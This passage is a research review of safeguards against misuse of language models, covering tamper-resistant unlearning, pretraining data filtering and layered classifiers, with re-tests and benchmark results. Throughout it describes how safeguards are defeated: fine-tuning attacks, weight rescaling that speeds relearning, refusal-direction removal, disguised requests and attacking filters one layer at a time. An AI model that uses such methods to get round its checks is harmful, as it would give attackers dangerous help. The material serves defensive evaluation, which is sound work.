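Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the unlearning method RMU on Llama 3 8B. RMU lowered the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2% and its score on other subjects by only 1.5 points. They then attacked the model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, where a step is one update of the weights based on a batch of examples. The biosecurity score rose to 64.9% on average. An attacker could therefore restore most of what unlearning had suppressed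 with only some text on the subject and a short training run.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also developed a method called TAR, which attacks the model repeatedly during training so that it learns to withstand fine-tuning. TAR works as follows:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the model.
2. Make a copy and attack it with 64 steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted subject.
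3. Measure how well the attacked copy has relearned the subject.
4. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving its performance on other text.
5. Repeat with other attacks, 750 times in all.

This gives a problem with two levels. On the inner level, the attacker starts from the released weights $\theta$ and takes $k$ steps that reduce the attacker's own loss:

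$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta_j), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \text{attack}(\theta) = \theta_k$$

On the outer level, the developer looks for starting weights from which such attacks fail:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

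$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy still does badly on the unwanted subject, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still does well on everything else. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these aims. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of an attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates this by calculating the correction for the attacked copy and applying it to the original.

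The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for maximizing its uncertainty instead eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

The table gives WMDP scores before the attacks and averaged over them afterwards.

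| Safeguard on Llama 3 8B | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, before and after | 31.2% → 64.9% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 29.5% → 42.2% |
| TAR, before and after | 28.1% → 35.2% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

TAR's scores stayed close to chance, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on other subjects. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

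### How re-testing changed the conclusion

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the biosecurity model that the TAR team released. They used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack TAR was designed to resist, and found that small changes to the attack or the test reversed the result.

The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to repeat three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds, using the original code. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with a score of about 45%. In the new runs, the best score for each attack was above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate for the runs that produced them, but an attacker can run an attack several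 times and keep the best result.

The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the TAR team's training code with a widely used standard library. They also found that some attacks had failed because TAR made the first few updates extremely large, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with smaller updates avoided this and restored most of the score every time. TAR's protection seems to have depended largely on the first few updates, the same weakness its developers had tried to remove by changing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$.

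The TAR team had already found that training a small adapter, instead of all the weights, largely defeated the safeguard. Only two of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined used adapters, so the average across attacks hid this result. If 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two restore it to 65%, the average is below 31%, but an attacker who uses either of those two recovers nearly everything. The version they examined also claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version claims hundreds.

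Qi and colleagues raised the score of an earlier TAR model without attacking it. The model scored near chance when the test recorded its preferred answer letter, but above 45% when they put the questions in its normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers. The TAR team's second version no longer had this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

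If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated text shouldn't bring that knowledge back. Yet Qi and colleagues restored much of a TAR-protected model's biosecurity score by fine-tuning it on text that TAR's developers had chosen as safe to keep. RepNoise is meant to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions, but they largely restored a RepNoise-protected model's harmful answers by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. Both methods had apparently made the information harder to reach without removing it. TAR still makes some fine-tuning procedures less reliable, which may stop a careless attacker but not one who tries a few alternatives.

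### Keeping the material out of pretraining

A model can't have hidden knowledge of something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. It flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The second stage, which was optional, used a small classifier to identify which flagged documents were harmless enough to keep. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The weak version used the classifier only in the last part of training, which covered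 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to remove flawed questions from the WMDP biology test. A model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, and three other models all answered 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question. On the 868 questions that remained, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Filtering hardly affected general ability. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better on three other tests.

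The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted all of this fine-tuning, which was more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, which the researchers had used as an unlearning method for comparison.

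An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to train the model on suitable text. The training takes little computation, since the longest attack ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be the main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. But they don't know how much effort it would take to build a dangerous dataset, or how well a model would learn from a poor one.

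An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. However, an attacker who can find such a passage may not need much help from the model.

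Filtering also does little to make a model refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text from its training data. This model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts full of example exchanges. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to a harmful request.

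### Does filtering make relearning slow?

Later studies agree that filtering training data weakens a model's knowledge of a subject, but they differ widely on how hard that knowledge is to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to the models' other abilities. For their largest models, this made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient.

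Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo such filtering. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters, then counted the tokens of medical papers that each needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. DETER, their own method, combines document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. For the largest models, the results were:

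| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone (2.09 million tokens versus 0.10 million), with little loss of general performance. But both amounts are small. The smaller is roughly the length of a novel, and the larger is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 305 million tokens did not undo their filter.

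The two results are compatible because the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, and some of that skill may come from picking up the style of the papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer specialised questions. The choice of measure also affected how the methods ranked within Glarou and Jaggi's study. By their main measure, recovery took nine times as many tokens with DETER as with token filtering, but on medical questions the two methods had converged by the end of a longer attack.

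Researchers also disagree about whether filtering lasts longer in bigger models. Glarou and Jaggi found that document filtering was no harder to undo in their largest model than in their smallest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, but larger models needed more computation.

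The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that how much a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties. Take a toy model whose output is the product $ab$. With $a = b = 1$ the output is 1, and with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ it is also 1. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the output by about

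$$-\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The bracket equals 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast, although both give the same answer at the start. Large language models also multiply some of their weights together, so an attacker can scale some of these weights up and others down to change how fast the model learns without changing its initial behavior.

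Rosati and colleagues did this to the models released with *Deep Ignorance*, then trained them for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions:

| Model | Score on the training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. It also made the unfiltered model, which still had all its knowledge, look more resistant than the filtered one. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing.

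Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but their experiment is too narrow to establish that. It used three runs of a short attack on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The fastest filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one on new questions. An attacker could also try to speed up the unfiltered model, so the fairest comparison would be between the fastest version of each. The optimiser matters too, because the formula above applies to plain gradient descent and may not apply to other optimisers.

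### What a claim of tamper resistance has to specify

Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by outsiders put the best at several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*. The number of steps is itself a poor unit, because a step can use one example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest attacks in earlier studies, including work by Che and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues on models with suppressed knowledge. Multiplying the most steps by the largest batch gives an upper limit on the examples processed:

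| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but may have used far less data. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but on possibly as few as two and a half times as many examples. The number of examples is also an incomplete measure, since a model learns more from a page of relevant science than from a page about something else.

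TamperBench standardises the attacks so that researchers can compare defences. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They kept the highest StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21. Separate tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

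The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but can answer very little correctly. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. Defences should also be checked for lost ability. TAR lowered the worst StrongREJECT score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from not following the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

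Hossain and colleagues also showed that how well a defence appears to work can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned this way scored at least 0.82. A paper that reported only the weak attack could truthfully call Booster tamper-resistant. These tests cover defences that protect refusals, so they don't show how well filtering works.

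Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that it is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* gives the example of SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Removing the refusal direction doesn't trigger this damage because it involves no fine-tuning. On AdvBench requests, one randomly chosen version of this edit succeeded 4% of the time against a Llama 3.1 8B model with SEAM. When the attacker could try all 96 versions on each request, at least one succeeded for 96% of requests.

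## Filters and monitoring outside the model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can place filters around it, watch how each account uses it, and ban customers who keep trying to misuse it. The filters are usually classifiers, which are AI models that score requests or answers for how harmful they are. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

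### How the layers combine

An attack gets a harmful answer only if it passes every layer. Let $q$ be the share of attacks that a layer lets through. If the layers fail independently of one another, the share that passes all three is

$$q_{\text{input}} \times q_{\text{refusal}} \times q_{\text{output}}$$

If each layer lets through 10%, only 0.1% of attacks succeed. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when an attacker or tester doesn't face all three layers:

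| Who is attacking | Input filter | Refusal training | Output filter | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chat customer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| A customer who prefills the answer | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A customer who has fine-tuned the refusals away | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| A tester using a version without filters | None | 10% | None | 10% |
| Someone who has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals | None | 100% | None | 100% |

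Access to log-probabilities leaves all three layers in place but makes the refusal training easier to get past. The fine-tuning row omits any screening of the training data.

Account monitoring and bans work differently, by limiting how often someone can try. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Now suppose the provider notices a share $f$ of failed attempts and bans the account each time it does. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

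$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $f$ at 10%, this is about 1%. But an attacker with a hundred accounts would again have a 63% chance, so the effectiveness of bans depends on how well the provider controls who can open a new account. A ban also can't take back an answer the attacker has already received, so it does more against an attacker who needs many answers than against one who needs a single answer.

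### When one attack fools every layer

Real layers rarely fail independently. Developers may train two filters on similar examples, or build both from similar language models, and a disguise that fools one may then fool the other. The correct calculation asks how each layer does against the attacks that got past the layers before it:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(\text{input fails}) \times P(\text{refusal fails} \mid \text{input fails}) \times P(\text{output fails} \mid \text{both fail})$$

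Suppose that one attack in ten is skilful and has a 73% chance of passing each of three layers, while the rest have a 3% chance. Each layer, tested separately, lets through 10% of attacks, because $0.1 \times 0.73 + 0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.1$. But the share that passes all three is $0.1 \times 0.73^3 + 0.9 \times 0.03^3$, or 3.9%, which is 39 times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the three averages.

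This also changes how much an attacker gains from fine-tuning. With independent layers, removing the refusals raises the success rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. In the example with skilful attacks, removing them raises the rate only from 3.9% to 5.4%, because a filter would have stopped most of the attacks that the refusals stopped.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its own filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without harmlessness training then wrote requests and answers in the listed categories to serve as training data. The researchers varied these examples by translating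 and rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they had a model devise further attacks. They also included harmless text so that the filters would learn not to block it. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

The output filter has to judge unfinished answers, because customers see the words as the model writes them. It gives each token a score $z_\tau$ and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. By the end of training, the estimate at position $t$ is

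$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The estimate can rise but never fall, which matches how the filter works in use. Once the score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off and can't change its mind later.

Anthropic tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted included answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail given by a model without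 safeguards, although nine included such answers to more than six. No report included answers that matched that model's full detail for more than five questions.

The system the testers attacked was too restrictive to sell, because its filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. However, the grading probably overstated the attacks' success. The most successful testers mostly reworded the questions into more innocent ones, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the facts the grader checked for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked only because a software error kept sending text after the output filter had flagged it. A test of the filter alone would have missed this error.

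The programme didn't test account bans. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, so a few blocked requests evidently didn't end anyone's participation. An ordinary customer with that many blocked requests might lose their account.

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the decision to reward only a universal jailbreak, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct help at many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who can find the missing steps elsewhere also doesn't need the model to answer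 everything.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the filters to block help with chemical weapons. On jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the filters' training, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. They also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

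To see what each layer contributed, the researchers reran a sample of the prompts from the HackerOne programme with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Each row counts only the attacks that got past every safeguard listed, so these figures already reflect any correlation between the layers. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input filter then stopped about six in seven of the remaining attacks, and the output filter stopped three in four of those that got past it. Someone using these attacks who removed the refusals but still faced both filters would probably have gained very little.

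The 14% in this table and the 86% in the automated test are both for Claude models protected by refusal training alone. The gap comes largely from the choice of prompts. The automated test included only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards. Many of the HackerOne prompts failed even on such a model, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.

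Anthropic also held a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. It had eight levels about chemical weapons, and VentureBeat reported that the aim was to beat them all with one jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants later passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a true universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the classifiers didn't fully prevent such attacks.

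### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past the original design by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful in isolation. The disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The difference between the two disguises worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

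The main remedy was an exchange classifier, a filter that reads the answer together with the request. It worked better than the old pair of filters but cost 50% more. A cheaper filter placed in front of it saved money by checking all traffic and passing on only the suspicious part, about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the cheaper filter doesn't refuse anything itself.

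In the final version, the cheap filter is a probe that reads the activations the guarded model computes anyway, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost. Training it was awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that sentence although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training at each position $t$ by

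$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score. Positions where the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so it can treat a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a heavy penalty.

The probe also provides direct evidence about correlated failures. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though the two filters needed more compute. A layer's value therefore depends on both how many mistakes it makes and whether the other layers make the same ones.

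A probe is only partly outside the model because it reads the model's activations. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so a provider that sells fine-tuning would need to check that the probe still works on each customer's version.

People tested each design by looking for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions. The table labels a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

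| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Cost compared with the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

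The newer filters clearly use less compute, but the evidence that they are more robust is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks. Testers found one, but the difference could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had eight, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate, which is stronger evidence. However, the models behind the filters also changed between tests, and so did the questions and rewards in some cases.

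Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their own version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the same kind of programme had also found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's result is therefore good evidence that it resists the kind of people who enter such programmes, but weaker evidence that it would resist a well-equipped team.

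### Attacking the layers one at a time

Layered filters are far easier to beat if the system reveals which layer blocked a request, because an attacker can then work on each layer separately instead of all at once. Suppose that one in 1,000 tricks works against each of two filters. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about a million tries to find a pair that works, while one who also learns which filter blocked it needs about 2,000, or about 1,000 for each filter.

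McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI demonstrated this in *STACK* (2025) on a system they had built from open-weight models. It consisted of Qwen3 14B with an input filter and an output filter. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too strict for most products. The test requests all sought help with plainly catastrophic harm, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer received the highest possible harm rating.

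Three existing jailbreak methods, aimed at the system as a whole, succeeded on 0% of these requests. The researchers then developed an attack on each layer in turn, using feedback about which layer had blocked each attempt, and combined the attacks. The best of their four combinations succeeded on 71%. The 0% result was accurate for attacks not adapted to the defence, but it would have given a developer false confidence, as tests with fixed prompts did for the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

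McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a different system of their own and transferred it to this one, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. They present this as a case in which the attacker can't see which layer blocked a request, but to save time they chose the best candidate attacks by testing them on the target's individual layers. A real attacker without that access would have to compare candidates on the whole system, which would take more queries.

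The filters made the attack less effective. Without them, the combined attack did worse than one of the ordinary jailbreaks, because the parts meant for the filters interfered with the request. The system was probably weaker than a leading company's, since its filters were small and the output filter read only finished answers. The researchers expected their transferred attack to fail against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it. Still, they report that attacking layers separately also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

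They advise providers to make every refusal look the same, whichever layer it comes from. At the time, Claude Opus 4's API named the layer responsible, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5. Response times can also reveal the layer, so a request should go through all the layers even after one has flagged it for blocking. Providers should also keep their filters, and closely related ones, out of open-weight releases and public moderation services, where attackers could practise on them. These measures would make it harder for honest developers to learn why the system rejected a harmless request.

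### Testing with the filters switched off

Providers sometimes give testers a version of a model without its filters. One reason is that when the input filter blocks a request, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused it or whether the output filter would have caught the answer. Outside evaluators may have only a week to find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and getting past the filters would use up some of that time. Providers also need to know what protection would remain if a filter failed or someone stole the weights.

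For any one attack, the result without filters sets a ceiling on the result with them:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{product}} \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without filters}}$$

If the model is otherwise unchanged, adding filters can only reduce the number of attacks that succeed. So if capable testers can't get dangerous help from the unfiltered model, the product is safe from the same attacks. But when testers do succeed, the result doesn't show how many of their attacks the filters would stop, so a finding that they broke the unfiltered model in ten minutes may be very weak evidence about the product.

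Multiplying the unfiltered success rate by the share of attacks that the filters miss in a separate test gives an unreliable estimate of the success rate with filters, because the failures can be correlated and attackers change their methods when they face filters. The HackerOne prompts did poorly even on a model with no safeguards, and an attacker who knew there were none would have asked more directly. The ceiling therefore applies to each attack separately, and an attack that does poorly on the bare model may still be the best one against the product.

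Results measured with filters on need a date and a description of the filter settings, because a provider can retrain a filter or change its threshold without renaming the model. Some filters, like Gemini's in the tests by Brůna and colleagues, are also off by default.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. If a new model's harmful answers could do ten times as much damage, the filters would have to let through a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same.

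On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

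The announcement came in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. On that view, a weak filter is a reason to hold back a model even if its refusal training has improved. The decision also shows how much Anthropic relies on protections outside the model, since the state of the classifiers wouldn't need to delay a launch if refusal training alone were enough for its most capable models.

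The essay also announced a separate measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next-generation model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic wants to use that time to improve the model's alignment and tighten security around the weights, which a thief could run without any filters.

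## Whether models keep their ranking when the tier changes

Most comparisons of safeguards test models at a single tier, usually chat. A reader may accept that success rates rise with deeper access and still expect the order to hold, so that the safest model in chat is also the safest after prefilling or fine-tuning. The order can break down in two ways. In a reversal, the safer model at one tier is the weaker one at another. In compression, all the models fail, and the differences between them disappear. These invented success rates show both:

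| Model | Chat | Prefilling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 97% |

Model A is much safer than Model B in chat but much less safe with prefilling. After fine-tuning, there is no meaningful difference in safety between them. A company whose customers can prefill should therefore prefer B, despite A's better chat result, but a developer about to publish weights has no reason to prefer either model for its refusals.

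### Measuring whether two rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. One common version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair among $n$ models:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

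For A and B, tau is −1 between chat and prefilling. It is also −1 between chat and fine-tuning, although that "reversal" rests on one percentage point. If each model faced $n$ requests, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

With 100 requests per model, the gap between 98% and 97% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a second run could easily reverse the ranking. The 18-point gap in chat has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the ranking there would almost certainly stay the same.

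Testing more requests reduces sampling error but not grader error. If a grader misses 3% of one model's harmful answers and 1% of another's, two models that always comply will score 97% and 99%. Differences in false alarm rates can likewise separate the scores of two models that always refuse. Two models that both score 0% may also differ in strength, because one may start complying under a much weaker attack than the other. Small differences near 0% or 100% are best reported as ties.

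Ranks can have error margins too. Murphy and colleagues calculated them for their jailbreak-tuning attacks. They could say with 95% confidence that one type of attack was the most effective against GPT-4o, but only that it was among the top three against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same method would work for ranking models.

Compression can also lower a correlation when the models' true ranking hasn't changed, because noise determines the order of models with nearly equal scores. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore checked that no model's average vulnerability exceeded 0.9 before interpreting the low correlations it found.

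### Rankings that move within one tier

Rankings change even when access stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded one fixed set of responses from six models with 12 different wordings of the grader's instructions. The average tau between the resulting rankings was 0.89, or slightly less than one reversed pair out of 15. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while the four in the middle changed order. A tau of 0.89 between two tiers would therefore be no evidence that access affects rankings.

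Changing the attack or the requests affects the ranking more than changing the tier does. In *SoK* (2026), an attack called ActorAttack succeeded on 53% of HarmBench requests against OpenAI's o1-mini and 26.5% against Claude 3.7, while another called CipherChat succeeded on 0.5% against o1-mini and 42.5% against Claude. A third, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded more often against Claude on HarmBench (37%, versus 19.5% against o1-mini) but more often against o1-mini on a new set of requests (36%, versus 18% against Claude). The ranking also depends on whether testers average the results of several attacks or use only the most successful one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that 30 attacks on the larger gpt-oss model had an average success rate of only 9%, and half of them never worked, but one reached 82%.

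One of the largest reversals in earlier sections involved tool use rather than deeper access. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate was about 22 points above Ministral 3 8B's in chat, but about 36 points below when the models were told to use tools. The change in grading method probably explains only part of that swing.

Separate studies usually differ in many ways at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. It warns against treating this drop as progress, because the two editions used different models, requests, attacks and graders. Three models, including Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

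### Circuit breakers and a genuine reversal

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested the same models at several tiers with HarmBench requests and one grader. Their defence trains a small adapter on two kinds of text. If $r$ is the original model's activation and $r'$ the defended model's, training minimises

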